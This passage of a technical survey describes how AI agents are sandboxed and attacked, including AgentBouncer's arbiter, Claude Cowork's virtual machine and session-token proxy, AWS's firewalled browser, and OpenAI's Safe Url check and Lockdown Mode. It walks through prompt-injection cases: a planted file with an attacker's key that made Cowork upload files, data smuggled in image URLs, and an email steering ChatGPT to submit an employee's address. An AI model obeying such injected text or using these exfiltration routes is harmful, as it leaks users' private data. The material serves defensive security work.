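Asking a model about every operation would be far too slow, so AgentBouncer first checks its earlier decisions and a profile of 60 standing permissions, such as running trusted system programs. If neither settles the matter, the operation goes to the model, which Joos and Pradel call the arbiter. The arbiter receives the user's task, the agent's current command and the agent's stated reason for it, and judges whether the operation is necessary and safe. It refuses unsafe operations even if they seem necessary. If the need is unclear, it must be more confident that the operation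 is safe to allow it. A refused operation fails with a permission error, and the agent can continue with the rest of its task.

#### The evaluation

Joos and Pradel created 340 attacks by combining 85 harmful goals, such as stealing data and deleting system files, with four delivery methods: injecting instructions into the task, supplying a malicious tool, planting a script on the machine and planting code in the project. During the attacks, the agent was trying to fix real software bugs from SWE-bench Verified, a standard coding benchmark. Both the agent and the arbiter ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna.

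Joos and Pradel also tested five other defences and a version of AgentBouncer without the arbiter:

| Defence | How it decides | Attacks that succeeded | Bugs fixed when not under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Allows everything | 99.4% | 71.5% |
| LlamaGuard-Prompt | A model checks the initial prompt | 84.1% | 75.3% |
| Drift | A model compares tool calls with a plan | 83.5% | 67.1% |
| AgentSentinel | A model reviews operations after they happen | 33.8% | 76.5% |
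| AgentSpec | Fixed rules check tool calls | 28.8% | 63.5% |
| LlamaGuard-Tool | A model checks each tool call | 11.5% | 1.2% |
| AgentBouncer | A model judges operations before they happen | 10.6% | 72.9% |
| AgentBouncer without the arbiter | Standing permissions only | 0% | 8.2% |

The last two rows show the arbiter's effect. The standing permissions alone stopped every attack but also stopped the agent from saving its changes to the code. With the arbiter, 36 attacks got through, but the agent fixed about as many bugs as with no defence. Joos and Pradel acknowledge that fixed rules may be enough for a task whose needs are known in advance.

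The network results suggest that inspecting whole requests catches more attacks. In one attack, a script read a configuration file and tried to post its contents to an unrelated server. The arbiter usually let the script read the file, which is harmless in itself, but blocked the post every time. AgentSentinel, which cannot inspect a request's full address or body, classified the attacker's connection as safe in 32 of 100 network attacks, compared with 2 for AgentBouncer. The comparison is imperfect because the two systems differ in other ways, and neither is a host-name allowlist like Claude Code's.

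AgentBouncer added about 47 seconds to tasks that otherwise took a minute, and about a third of a cent in model costs. An average task involved about 28,000 decisions, but only about eight reached the arbiter.

The proxy is an enforced limit, but the arbiter's decisions are a model's judgement, which an attacker can try to influence through the user's task or the agent's stated reasons. Attacks that injected text into the task succeeded 14.1% of the time, compared with 7.1% for other attacks. Most successful attacks involved operations that did not look clearly harmful, such as reading a possibly sensitive file. The attacks came from a prepared set, so the results do not show how well AgentBouncer would resist an attacker who kept adapting to its refusals.

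Joos and Pradel tested one command-line agent and no browser. In principle, a decrypting proxy could recognise the request behind a harmful click, which Chromium's system-call filter cannot do. But opening a single page can trigger dozens of requests, and the arbiter took about 3.3 seconds per decision, so a browser would need standing permissions or remembered decisions for nearly all of those requests.

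### Four personal agents and their network filters

These designs are stricter than what many people run at home. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) examined four open-source agents in May: OpenClaw, a popular assistant that can use a person's files, messages and online accounts, and three similar systems, IronClaw, Nanobot and NemoClaw. Only NemoClaw, which runs OpenClaw inside a container, fully filtered network traffic. IronClaw had an allowlist for some of its tools, and OpenClaw and Nanobot had no network filtering.

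Pirch and colleagues installed each agent in a virtual machine, mostly with the recommended default settings, and used the kernel to monitor what it did. They counted an attack as successful if it worked at least once in three attempts. They could make three of the four agents fetch an arbitrary web address, but NemoClaw prevented it.

Pirch and colleagues studied four agents, which is too few to show how common network filtering is. They left out coding agents such as Claude Code because those run in more tightly controlled environments. But they picked the most popular project of each of four types, so the weaknesses they found affect software that many people use.

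All four agents, including NemoClaw, also sent messages to people they were not authorized to contact. A filter that checks only destinations cannot prevent this if the agent needs the messaging service for its work, because permitted and forbidden recipients use the same service. Pirch and colleagues suggest also restricting which accounts an agent can contact.

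## Isolating the whole machine: Claude Cowork and Amazon's hosted browser

Chromium's sandbox, Sandlock and Claude Code's sandbox confine programs that share a kernel with the rest of the computer. Giving the agent its own machine isolates it more strongly. Anthropic does this for Claude Cowork, its agent for general office work, and Amazon does it for a browser it rents to developers.

### Virtual machines and gVisor

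A process sandbox relies on the host's own kernel, so a kernel bug can expose the whole computer. A virtual machine has its own guest kernel, which handles system calls from the programs inside it. A hypervisor confines that kernel to the memory, processor time and devices assigned to it. An attacker who takes over the guest kernel controls the virtual machine but not the host. To reach the host, they would need a flaw in the hypervisor or in a channel between the two, such as a shared folder.

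gVisor, an open-source project from Google, falls between a process sandbox and a virtual machine. It does much of a kernel's work while running as an ordinary program. When confined code tries to open a file, gVisor receives the system call and handles it, using a much smaller set of calls to the host kernel. The host kernel is still shared, but the confined code never calls it directly. Programs that make many system calls run more slowly as a result.

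Virtual machines vary widely in the resources they need. Wang and Zheng's figure of 100 to 200 milliseconds to start one applies to small machines with little in them. Cowork's was a full Linux system on the user's own computer. Pluto Security's *Inside Claude Cowork* found that on a Mac it had a 10-gigabyte disk image, four processor cores and 4 gigabytes of memory.

Anthropic uses gVisor containers to isolate the code that Claude runs in claude.ai, its chat service. The containers run on Anthropic's servers and lose their files when the session ends. A hijacked agent can do very little damage there, but Claude also can't work on the files on a user's computer. A breakout would put Anthropic and its other customers most at risk, so before launch the engineers worked mostly on traditional security, such as configuring networks and controlling access between internal services.

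### Cowork's own kernel and chosen folders

Claude Code's permission prompts rely on the user being able to read shell commands. Cowork's typical user can't be expected to judge whether a command that finds and deletes temporary files is safe, so Anthropic decided that Cowork needed an always-on boundary that doesn't depend on the user's judgement.

The first version of Cowork ran inside a virtual machine on the user's desktop, using the hypervisor that Apple or Microsoft supplies with the operating system. The virtual machine had its own Linux kernel, file system and process list. Cowork mounted the work folder that the user selected and a folder of Claude's settings, which made them appear in the virtual machine's file system. Nothing else on the host was visible from inside.

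Users can give Claude read-only access to a folder, permission to read and write but not delete, or full access. An approved folder might contain links, which are files that point to other locations, and these can lead outside the folder. Cowork must therefore work out where a path ends before checking whether Claude may use it.

The user's credentials stay in the host's keychain, the operating system's protected store for passwords. The virtual machine receives a token with limited rights that lasts for one session, and Anthropic can revoke it without affecting the user's login. Someone who took over the virtual machine could misuse that token and damage the mounted folder, but could steal passwords only if the user had left some in the folder.

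Anthropic counts six isolation mechanisms in this design. Two operate outside the guest kernel and would still work if an agent gained root inside the machine. The other four depend on the guest, and Anthropic deliberately kept them minimal. Consistent with this, Pluto Security found no firewall rules inside the guest and concluded that the virtual machine's boundary provided nearly all the isolation.

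### Moving the agent loop out

At first, the agent loop also ran inside the virtual machine, where Claude was an ordinary Linux user. Unlike in Claude Code, no program outside the virtual machine could exempt a command from the sandbox.

The drawback was that Cowork stopped working whenever the virtual machine failed to start, so Anthropic moved the loop onto the host and left code execution inside the machine. Claude could then still talk to the user after a failure and help find the problem. Anthropic also moved local MCP servers onto the host because they were hard to audit inside the machine and broke when it was updated. Some also needed a database or another program on the host anyway.

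The virtual machine still restricts the files and network that Claude's code can reach, so Anthropic describes the effect on security as minimal. But according to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview*, Claude's file tools and web fetching in local sessions now run directly on the user's device. A permission system in the application limits them to connected folders and applies the organisation's network settings. For those tools, Anthropic's own software has replaced the hypervisor as the barrier, and it is less proven. Local MCP servers run with the same permissions as any other program the user installs.

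Cowork does handle a missing sandbox more cautiously than Claude Code. If the virtual machine is unavailable, shell commands fail with an error.

The virtual machine can also fail to contain the agent. TechRadar's *It's not just OpenAI models escaping and running riot* describes a demonstration by the security firm Accomplish AI in which Cowork got out of its local virtual machine and reached files on the host Mac.

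### Moving the machine to the cloud

Anthropic has since moved most of Cowork off the user's computer. *A quote from Felix Rieseberg* (Willison, 2026) reproduces a post in which Rieseberg, who works at Anthropic, gave practical reasons for the move. Users disliked the local machine's effect on disk space, battery life and speed, and their tasks stopped when they closed their laptops.

On individual plans, new Cowork tasks have run in the cloud since October 6, 2026. Organisations can still use local sessions, and cloud sessions are off by default for Anthropic's Enterprise customers. Each cloud session runs the agent loop and any code Claude runs in a temporary sandbox on Anthropic's servers. The sandbox can't reach private network addresses, and all its traffic must pass through an external proxy that applies an allowlist. Any tokens in the sandbox expire within hours. Tokens for connected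 services, such as a user's email, never enter it because other Anthropic servers call those services.

A bug in the sandbox would now expose Anthropic's servers before it exposed the user's laptop. In exchange, any local file that Claude opens goes to Anthropic for processing instead of staying on the device. Claude reaches those files through the Claude Desktop app, which must be open and checks each request against the folders the user has connected.

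### Data that left by a permitted route

A virtual machine can limit what an agent is able to steal. In the February 2026 exercise, Claude Code sent out the employee's cloud credentials, and Anthropic comments that a human contractor given the same prompt would have done so too. In Cowork, code in the virtual machine could not have read the credentials unless the user had mounted the folder that held them. This would not protect a user if an attacker had persuaded them to mount their entire home folder.

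After the exercise, staff shared the working prompt on the company's internal Slack, and someone pointed out that some of Anthropic's agents read messages there. The team added a marker to the discussion so that they would notice if an agent picked up the prompt.

Restricting the network is harder when the agent needs the service that an attacker wants to use. An outside researcher reported such a case in Cowork. A file in the user's work folder contained hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the folder and uploaded them to that account.

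The upload went to api.anthropic.com, which was on Cowork's allowlist because the product cannot function without it. The proxy checked the destination and correctly let the request through. The hypervisor also worked as intended, since Claude read only files the user had shared with it.

This case led Anthropic to treat an allowlist entry as a grant of capability. Anthropic had allowed an address so that Cowork could communicate with its model, but that address also accepted file uploads to any Anthropic account. Whoever writes an allowlist therefore needs to know what each service on it can do, including functions the agent has no reason to use. Those functions may change after the list is written.

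#### The session-token proxy

Anthropic fixed the problem with a second proxy inside the virtual machine, which intercepts traffic to the company's API. It works like this:

1. When a session starts, Anthropic gives the virtual machine its own session token.
2. The proxy intercepts each request to the API and reads the token or key attached to it.
3. If the request carries the machine's own token, the proxy passes it on. It rejects requests with any other key, including one that an attacker has planted in a file.
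4. The proxy also blocks certain headers, the fields of extra information in a web request, that could make Anthropic's servers fetch material from elsewhere.

With this proxy in place, uploads can go only to the session's own account. Anthropic put the check inside the virtual machine because its servers can't distinguish a Cowork request from any other customer's request. An attacker's key is valid, and only a check inside the machine can detect that it didn't come from the session.

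A proxy inside the guest is easier to attack than one outside it, since its security depends on the guest's. The method also suits Anthropic's API unusually well, because Anthropic issues the tokens, knows what a legitimate request looks like and needs to permit only one account. An operator could build a similar check for another service by working out how it identifies accounts, but would have to do this for every service on the allowlist.

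It also can't stop misuse within the right account, such as an email to an attacker from the user's own address.

### What security teams can no longer see

Many companies install endpoint detection and response (EDR) software on employees' computers to monitor running programs and alert the security team to suspicious behaviour. When companies evaluated Cowork, their security teams asked why this software couldn't see what Claude was doing. The whole virtual machine appears to EDR on the host as a single process, and the boundary that contains Claude also prevents EDR from monitoring activity inside the machine.

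Anthropic first offered event logs that administrators could retrieve afterwards, and acknowledged that this was not the same as live monitoring. Anthropic's *Monitor Claude Cowork activity with OpenTelemetry* describes how organisations can stream events from local and cloud sessions into their own monitoring tools, including tool calls, file access and users' approval decisions. Anthropic is also testing running an organisation's EDR sensor inside the local virtual machine on macOS and Windows. The sensor doesn't cover cloud sessions, which run on computers the organisation doesn't own.

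Better logs only partly solve the problem. Anthropic points out that when a poisoned document steers an agent into sending data out, the log shows a successful call by an authorised account. To recognise the attack, a security team would need to know that the user never wanted the call. Anthropic therefore prefers to scan what tools return before Claude reads it, even though scanning adds delay and misses some attacks.

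### Cowork's browser is outside the virtual machine

Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork safely* warns that "Isolation limits where Claude's code runs", not what Claude reads or does. Web browsing is the clearest example, because Cowork can use either the Claude in Chrome extension or a browser built into the Claude Desktop app. Both run on the user's computer, even when the rest of the session is in the cloud.

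The cloud sandbox cannot reach a company's internal network, but the browser's traffic comes from the user's machine, so it can presumably open any internal site that the machine can. The network rules for the code Claude runs don't cover Claude in Chrome, web search or web fetching. Administrators have to restrict browsing separately, with lists of allowed and blocked sites that apply to both the Chrome extension and the built-in browser.

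The built-in browser gives users more control over logins. Anthropic's *Use the built-in browser in Claude Cowork* explains that it is separate from the user's own browser and starts without the user's logins. Users can sign in to sites one at a time or import cookies from another browser. The import screen labels banking and email sites and lists them first, but every site is selected by default, so a user who doesn't change the selection imports cookies for all of them. Anything the user signs in to remains available to Claude in later Cowork sessions on that computer.

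Owners of organisation accounts can turn off cookie import. Cookies that users have already imported stay until they expire or the user clears them.

In both browsers, Claude asks before acting on a site for the first time, Anthropic blocks high-risk sites, and automated checks compare each action with the user's request. Anthropic still strongly advises against using either browser for sensitive matters such as financial accounts or medical information.

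### Amazon's browser: one machine per session

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, puts the browser inside a virtual machine. Its AgentCore Browser is a version of Chrome that developers rent by the session. The agent loop can run elsewhere and control the browser over an encrypted connection, with commands to open pages, click or take screenshots.

Each session runs in its own microVM, a small virtual machine designed to start quickly, according to AWS's *Interact with web applications using Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Browser*. The microVM shares no processor, memory or file-system resources with other sessions. When the session ends, AWS shuts the machine down and clears its memory. Sessions last 15 minutes unless the developer sets another limit, up to eight hours. If a page took over the browser through a software bug, none of the developer's own files would be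 there, and the page would lose control of it when the session ended.

Developers can let a person watch a session live and take control. They can also disconnect the agent while that person types a password, so the agent never sees it. Once reconnected, the agent can use the logged-in account through the browser's cookies.

AWS also lets developers save those cookies in a profile and load them into later sessions, so people don't have to log in each time. But if an attacker hijacks the agent in any session that loads the profile, they can use every account saved in it. AWS advises developers to restrict who can use each profile.

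Security teams can see much more of an agent's activity in Amazon's hosted browser than in Cowork's virtual machine. Developers can record clicks, form entries, changes to the page and network requests, then replay the session as a video. Recordings of a logged-in session may contain private information, so they need protection.

### Limiting the browser to listed domains

By default, AgentCore's browser can reach the public internet. Developers can route its traffic through their own proxy, but AWS warns that this is only a browser setting and does not guarantee that all traffic will use the proxy. Claude Code's sandbox, by contrast, gives programs no connection except through its proxy.

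To enforce a limit at the network level, a developer can place the browser in a virtual private cloud, a private network within AWS, and route its traffic through AWS Network Firewall. AWS's *Control which domains your AI agents can access* sets out the path of a request:

1. The browser, which has no public internet address, tries to open an encrypted connection to a website.
2. The private network's routing rules send the traffic through a gateway that replaces the browser's private address with a public one, and then to the firewall.
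3. The firewall allows the browser and the site to make initial contact, because the browser names the site only after that.
4. The browser sends its first encryption message. This contains the Server Name Indication, or SNI, which gives the name of the site in readable form.
5. The firewall compares that name with the allowlist. It forwards traffic for a listed domain and drops the rest, so a blocked page fails to load.

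For unencrypted web traffic, the firewall reads the site's name from the request instead. It can log blocked attempts, which may help a security team notice that a page is trying to redirect an agent.

AWS's sample allowlist includes wikipedia.org and stackoverflow.com with their subdomains, but also all of amazonaws.com, which AWS warns is very broad. Customers use addresses under amazonaws.com for public storage and their own programs, so the entry lets an agent reach services that AWS doesn't run, including any that an attacker could rent. Anthropic had the same problem with its own API, on a much smaller scale. AWS recommends using private connections to the Amazon services an agent needs and allowing only specific outside domains.

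AWS's documentation site loads material from awsstatic.com and cloudfront.net, so it may not display properly unless the developer allows those domains too. Many companies deliver content through cloudfront.net, so allowing the whole domain also lets in content unrelated to the documentation site.

#### What the firewall cannot see

The firewall can allow or block a webmail site as a whole, but it cannot distinguish reading mail from sending it, or one account from another. A proxy that does not decrypt traffic has the same limits.

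As with Claude Code's proxy, a program that supplies a false site name could get past the filter. AWS suggests adding rules for particular network addresses. It also recommends a separate filter for DNS, the system that translates site names into addresses, because DNS lookups can carry data out and the SNI rules don't inspect them. In November 2025, AWS (2025) announced a preview of a proxy version of the firewall that it says protects against false site names.

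Developers can have the firewall decrypt traffic and search it for patterns such as passwords or personal data. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore adds support for Chrome policies and custom root CA* (2026) announced support in March for the certificates this requires. Pattern searches can catch a card number being sent to the wrong site, but they might miss a confidential business plan because it matches no pattern.

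When several private networks share a firewall, it filters only traffic from its own network by default. Traffic from the others passes unfiltered until the developer adds their address ranges.

### When the browser is logged in

The designs differ most in which accounts a hijacked agent can reach.

| Browser | Where it runs | Accounts the agent can use | What limits the sites it can open |
|---|---|---|---|
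| Claude in Chrome | The user's own Chrome | Those the user is signed in to | Site permissions and administrators' lists |
| Cowork's built-in browser | The Claude Desktop app | Those the user imported or signed in to there | The same permissions and lists |
| AgentCore with Network Firewall | A separate microVM for each session | Those a person signed in to or a saved profile contains | An allowlist enforced outside the browser |

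Suppose a user asks an agent to sort their webmail, and one message contains an injected instruction to find a bank statement and send it to a stranger. In Chrome, the user may also be signed in to their bank. Anthropic's blocklist, the site prompts or the safety checks might stop the agent from opening the bank's site, but the bank's cookies are already in the browser. In Cowork's built-in browser, the agent can't access the bank account unless the user signed in to the bank in that browser or imported its cookie. With AgentCore, a developer can load only the webmail login and allow only the domains that the webmail needs, so the agent can't reach the bank even if it follows the injected instruction.

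If the bank statement is already in the mailbox, none of these boundaries keeps it from the attacker. The agent can attach the statement to an email and send it through the webmail service, which it has permission to use. The microVM protects the user's computer, and the firewall permits the connection. The session-token method doesn't help because the message comes from the correct account. Preventing this requires a rule about which messages the agent may send, or an account that can read and label mail but not send it.

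## OpenAI's link check: opening only addresses already public

Claude Code's proxy and AWS's firewall normally filter requests by host name, so they permit every page on an allowed site. OpenAI's check for ChatGPT is narrower. Before ChatGPT fetches a page or image on its own, the check compares the full web address, or URL, with an index of addresses that were already public. This is meant to stop an agent from leaking a user's data inside the address, a danger that OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) calls URL-based data exfiltration.

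### How an address carries private data

A web address specifies what a server should send back, and it can include extra text. In https://cakes.example/photo?size=large, the host is cakes.example, the path is /photo, and the part after the question mark is the query. The server receives the query whether or not it uses it.

Suppose a user has told ChatGPT that she is planning a surprise party for her brother Tom, and asks it to find a recipe for a lemon cake. One recipe page contains a prompt injection telling AI assistants to load a picture from the site and add the party details to the address. A model that complied would request something like this:

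https://cakes.example/photo?party=surprise-for-tom&cake=lemon

Websites commonly log the addresses that visitors request, so the site's owner could later read about the party in the log. The server can log the request even if the picture doesn't exist. TLS encryption doesn't prevent this, because it hides the address from machines along the way but still delivers it to the site.

The user might never notice, because software often loads embedded images and link previews in the background, and ChatGPT's visible reply could be an ordinary answer, such as a cake recipe.

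### Why OpenAI wanted more than a list of trusted sites

OpenAI considered letting the agent open links only to well-known websites. It concluded that this would help but would leave gaps.

Redirects create one gap. A redirect is a server's reply that gives the browser another address, which the browser normally opens automatically. Many legitimate sites use them. If a safety check covers only the first address, it may approve a request to a trusted site that ends up somewhere else.

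A strict list would also make the agent less useful, since people visit many sites besides the popular ones. ChatGPT would have to refuse to open unlisted sites or keep asking for permission. OpenAI feared that frequent false alarms would train people to click through warnings without thinking. Claude Code's users had similarly tired of its permission prompts.

### The public-address index

OpenAI decided to check the exact address instead of the site's reputation. The check works like this:

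1. A crawler, a program that scans public pages as a search engine does, records the addresses it finds. It has no access to users' conversations, accounts or personal data.
2. When the agent is about to fetch an address automatically, software looks for that address in the crawler's index.
3. If the index contains the address, the agent opens it.
4. If not, the software either tells the agent to try a different website or warns the user, who decides whether to open the link.

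The crawler had no access to the conversation, so an address it recorded is unlikely to contain anything the user said there. OpenAI presents this as a likelihood, not a proof.

In the cake example, the agent might first try to open https://cakes.example/lemon-drizzle. The crawler found that address on a public cooking forum months ago, so the address matches and the agent opens the page. The site's owner learns only that someone requested the lemon drizzle recipe.

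Next, the agent tries to load the picture with the party details in its address. The crawler may have recorded the picture's ordinary address, but nobody has published the version that mentions Tom, so there is no match. The software might tell the agent to find a recipe elsewhere. Otherwise the user sees a dialog titled "Check this link is safe", with a warning that the link is unverified and may share information from her conversation. The dialog also shows the address, so she can spot her brother's name and decline. An allowlist containing cakes.example would have let both requests through.

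The warning is less helpful when the address is hard to read. A model can encode data before adding it to the address. The user then sees what look like random characters and has to judge the link mostly by its host.

Some harmless addresses will also fail the check. The crawler may not yet have found a page published an hour ago, and it should never find a private parcel-tracking link. Many shops put a customer's search terms into the address of the results page, which may produce an address that nobody has published. A browsing agent is likely to encounter such addresses more often than a chatbot that mostly opens articles.

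#### Addresses that the user supplies

ChatGPT may also open addresses that are not in the index. Johann Rehberger, a security researcher who has studied these leaks since 2023, reviews the design in *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* on his blog, Embrace The Red. He believes ChatGPT treats an address as safe for the rest of a chat if the user typed it into a message. This spares users a warning about a link they chose themselves.

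Anthropic applies a related rule in its web-fetching tool for developers. Willison reports in *Claude API* that the tool refuses addresses Claude makes up but accepts those that appear in user messages and some tool results. He objects that developers often insert untrusted text into those messages, but still thinks the refusal stops the most common attacks, which require the model to build a new address containing the stolen data.

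OpenAI's check depends on whether an address was already public outside the conversation, so it can approve a public page that nobody has mentioned in it. Anthropic's rule depends on where the address appeared in the conversation, so its tool needs no index of the web and can open a private link that a user pastes in.

### From an image check to Safe Url

Rehberger reported the problem to OpenAI in early 2023, when the company had no bug bounty programme, and says it showed little interest in fixing it. He also told Microsoft, whose Bing Chat had the same weakness. In May 2023, Microsoft changed Bing Chat's settings so that the browser would generally not load outside images.

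OpenAI added its first check that December. Before displaying an image, ChatGPT's interface began querying an OpenAI service to determine whether the image was safe. Willison, in *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability*, welcomed the change but found it odd that OpenAI had not simply blocked images from other sites. OpenAI did not explain how the service decided, and Rehberger later found ways around it. He also found that the macOS and iOS apps lacked the check. According to Embrace The Red, OpenAI strengthened the check around August 2025, which stopped the attacks he had demonstrated. The January 2026 post and an accompanying paper explained the design.

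OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (March 2026) named the safeguard Safe Url and described its purpose more broadly. Safe Url is supposed to detect when the assistant would send a third party something it learned in a conversation. OpenAI then either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the transmission and tells the agent to find another way to do the task.

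The same mechanism covered two products in which an agent visits many pages. In Atlas, OpenAI's browser, it applied to page visits and bookmarks. In Deep Research, a ChatGPT feature that reads many sources and writes a report, it applied to page visits and searches. Checking searches makes sense because a search query, like an address, can carry private information.

OpenAI uses a similar approach for small applications that ChatGPT builds or runs. These applications run in a sandbox that detects unexpected communication and asks the user for consent.

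*OpenAI is shutting down its ChatGPT Atlas browser* (Stan, 2026) reported in July that OpenAI would close Atlas on 9 August and move its agentic browsing into the ChatGPT desktop app. *OpenAI Shutters Its Browser Amidst Major Changes* (MediaPost, 2026) reported that some features were also due to move to a Chrome extension. OpenAI's March description covers Atlas, so it does not establish that the extension applies Safe Url inside a user's ordinary Chrome browser.

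### What the check leaves open

In its January post, OpenAI promises only to prevent quiet leaks through the address itself. A page that passes the check may still contain false information, text meant to manipulate the user, or instructions aimed at the agent. An attacker can publish a page and wait for the crawler to find it, and its address will then pass, because the index shows only that an address is public, not who wrote the page.

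An address check also doesn't examine data in other parts of a request. When an agent submits a form, the text it typed usually goes in the body of the request while the address stays the same. The broader aim OpenAI set out in March would cover this, but the index alone could not detect it.

There is little public evidence of how well the check works. Neither OpenAI's post nor Rehberger's summary of the paper reports how many leaks it stops or how many harmless links it interrupts. OpenAI says most of the attacks it knows of fail earlier, because its safety training leads the agent to refuse. Safe Url is for cases in which the attack persuades the agent.

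An attack that OpenAI cites as an example shows why it wants this second line of defence. Outside researchers reported the attack, an email about a company restructuring, in 2025. Among ordinary-looking tasks, the email asked the assistant to extract an employee's name and address and submit them to a supposed compliance system. The attack worked in half of the tests in which a user asked ChatGPT to research that day's emails about a new employee process.

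#### Rehberger's assessment

Rehberger calls the new check "a significant improvement" that makes attacks more complex, but does not consider the problem solved. An agent can still reveal small amounts of information through its choice of public addresses to open, which he notes OpenAI also acknowledges in its paper. The index cannot prevent this because the crawler has recorded every address involved.

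He suggests that OpenAI could reduce, but not eliminate, these leaks by reusing a stored copy of a page for a few minutes or by stopping the agent from opening the same address twice in a session. He had not recently tested whether ChatGPT already did either.

His last concern is that OpenAI developers building a new feature may not know about the check or may forget to use it, as he has often seen happen with other security measures. The early macOS and iOS apps lacked the check, which gives him some grounds for worry. A proxy that carries all of a sandbox's traffic is less exposed to this problem, because a new feature inside the sandbox can't skip it by accident.

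#### OpenAI's position

OpenAI expects attackers to keep adapting and treats the link check as one layer of defence alongside model training, monitoring and repeated attempts by its own testers to break the system. It has little faith in filters that try to recognise malicious text before the agent reads it. The most effective injections now resemble con artists' tricks, and OpenAI compares spotting them to spotting a lie, often without the necessary context.

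OpenAI bases a better design on the controls around a customer-service worker who can issue refunds. Some customers will successfully lie to that worker, so the employer uses software that caps refunds and flags suspicious messages to limit the loss from any one deception. OpenAI recommends that developers ask what controls a human in the agent's position would be subject to, and build those. It expects a maximally intelligent model to resist manipulation better than a person would, but says using one may not always be feasible or affordable.

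### Lockdown Mode

OpenAI offers a stricter setting, Lockdown Mode, for people with particularly sensitive data. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced it in February for a small group of users, such as executives and security teams at prominent organisations. Lockdown Mode uses fixed rules, rather than a model's judgement, to turn off or restrict features that an attacker could use to get data out.

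When Lockdown Mode is on, ChatGPT can read only stored copies of web pages. Its requests stay within OpenAI's network, so a website's owner should not receive even the small signals that Rehberger describes. As of December 2026, OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* gives these effects:

| Feature | With Lockdown Mode on |
|---|---|
| Web browsing | Stored pages only, so results may be missing or out of date |
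| Agent mode | Off |
| Deep Research | Off |
| Images | ChatGPT may not show them in ordinary replies or fetch them from the web, but users can still upload and generate them |
| Canvas, a workspace for writing and code | Users cannot give the code it generates access to the network |
| File downloads | ChatGPT cannot download files to analyse, but can use files that the user uploads |
| Codex | No change to its network access |

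Connected apps, such as email, are harder to handle because people may need them for work. On personal accounts, Lockdown Mode blocks live access to outside services and changes made through apps when these conflict with its protections. In organisation-managed workspaces, administrators choose which apps and actions are available. OpenAI advises them to let an app send or change something only if they are confident that no attacker could see the result. An administrator following this advice might let ChatGPT read a mailbox but not send email.

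OpenAI has widened access to Lockdown Mode since February. It began with the Enterprise, Edu, Healthcare and Teachers versions of ChatGPT, and in June OpenAI started extending it to personal accounts and to small-business accounts that customers set up themselves. These users can now turn it off for a single chat. The December help page still lists protection against URL-based exfiltration among the safeguards that Lockdown Mode builds on, and it mentions no change to the link check.

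In November 2026, TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment* reported that the security firm Check Point had found a flaw that bypassed Lockdown Mode, and that OpenAI had patched it. OpenAI does not guarantee that the setting stops all exfiltration, and warns of remaining risk from apps that stay enabled, unforeseen combinations of features, and new techniques. An injected instruction in an uploaded file or a stored page can also still make ChatGPT's answer wrong.

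Willison (2026), in *OpenAI Help*, praised Lockdown Mode for targeting the exfiltration part of his lethal trifecta with rules that a clever prompt cannot bypass. He also concluded from its existence that ChatGPT's default settings do not robustly protect against a determined attacker. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, said that the setting removes some functionality and is worthwhile for people at higher risk. Lockdown Mode turns agent mode off, so people who use the setting cannot have ChatGPT operate a browser for them.

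## Keeping one site's data from another: Chrome's Agent Origin Sets and SOPGuard

OpenAI's link check examines the address an agent opens, but not what the agent types once the page has loaded. An agent could read the passport number in a user's airline booking and then put it in a public comment. Browsers have long had a rule that keeps one site's scripts from reading another site's data, but they don't apply it to agents. In 2025 and 2026, Google and several research groups tried to extend the rule to agents.

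### The same-origin policy

An origin is the combination of the scheme, host name and port in a web address. The port is a number that tells the server which of its services to use. When an address gives no port, browsers assume 443 for https and 80 for http. Two pages have the same origin only if all three parts match. Compared with https://shop.example/basket:

| Address | Same origin? | Reason |
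|---|---|---|
| https://shop.example/account | Yes | Only the path differs |
| http://shop.example/basket | No | Different scheme |
| https://www.shop.example/basket | No | Different host name |
| https://shop.example:8443/basket | No | Different port |

The same-origin policy dates from 1995, according to the University of Washington. It governs scripts, the programs that web pages run in the browser. Suppose a user has their bank open in one tab and a hostile site in another. The browser labels the hostile page's scripts with that page's origin and the bank's data with the bank's origin. If a script tries to read the data, the browser compares the labels and blocks access because they differ. The browser also blocks access if the hostile page embeds the bank's page in a frame, an area of one page that displays another.

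The policy doesn't restrict people. A user can copy an account number from the bank's page and paste it into any other site, and the browser treats this as the user's own decision.

### Why an agent gets past it

An agent moves data between sites much as a person does. As Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*, text the agent reads on one origin stays in its interaction history, the record of earlier steps that is sent to the model each time. When the agent later types into a page from another origin, it can include anything from that record. The browser never compares the two pages' origins, because no script has asked for another site's data.

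A person also decides what to paste, whereas an agent may be following text that a stranger left on the destination page. In *Mind the Web*, Shapira, Gandhi and colleagues (2025) steered four agents, including OpenAI's Operator, into nine kinds of harmful behaviour, such as leaking passwords and posting in the user's name. They used only the kind of text that anyone can post in a comment or review, with success rates between 80% and 100%. Claude Opus 5's results suggest that newer models resist such text far better.

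Shapira and colleagues recommended closer oversight, tighter limits on what agents can do, and checks of each step against the user's task. They acknowledged that stronger protection tends to make agents less autonomous.

Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested seven products in January and February 2026. ChatGPT Atlas in agent mode, Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Perplexity's Comet could all read frames from other origins. The assistants in Brave, Edge and Firefox did not read frames at all, even from the same origin, which is stricter than the policy requires, but Edge's assistant read other tabs freely. The researchers carried out a complete theft only on Atlas. The other three agents that could read frames refused to follow the test page's simple instructions, so their safety depended on the model continuing to refuse.

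Some agents also mixed up material from different sites in their chat history, so a false phone number from a fake bank page could later appear in an answer about the real bank, even without an injected instruction. In January 2026, the security firm Trail of Bits recommended that developers extend the same-origin policy to AI agents (*Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities*).

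### Chrome's Agent Origin Sets

Google had already published a design along these lines for the Gemini agent in Chrome. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, points out that agents have to work across sites, for example to collect ingredients from a recipe and put them in a supermarket basket. Applying the same-origin policy unchanged would make this impossible. In Google's design, Chrome instead keeps two lists of origins for each session, which it calls Agent Origin Sets:

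- **Read-only origins** are those whose content Chrome may show to the model.
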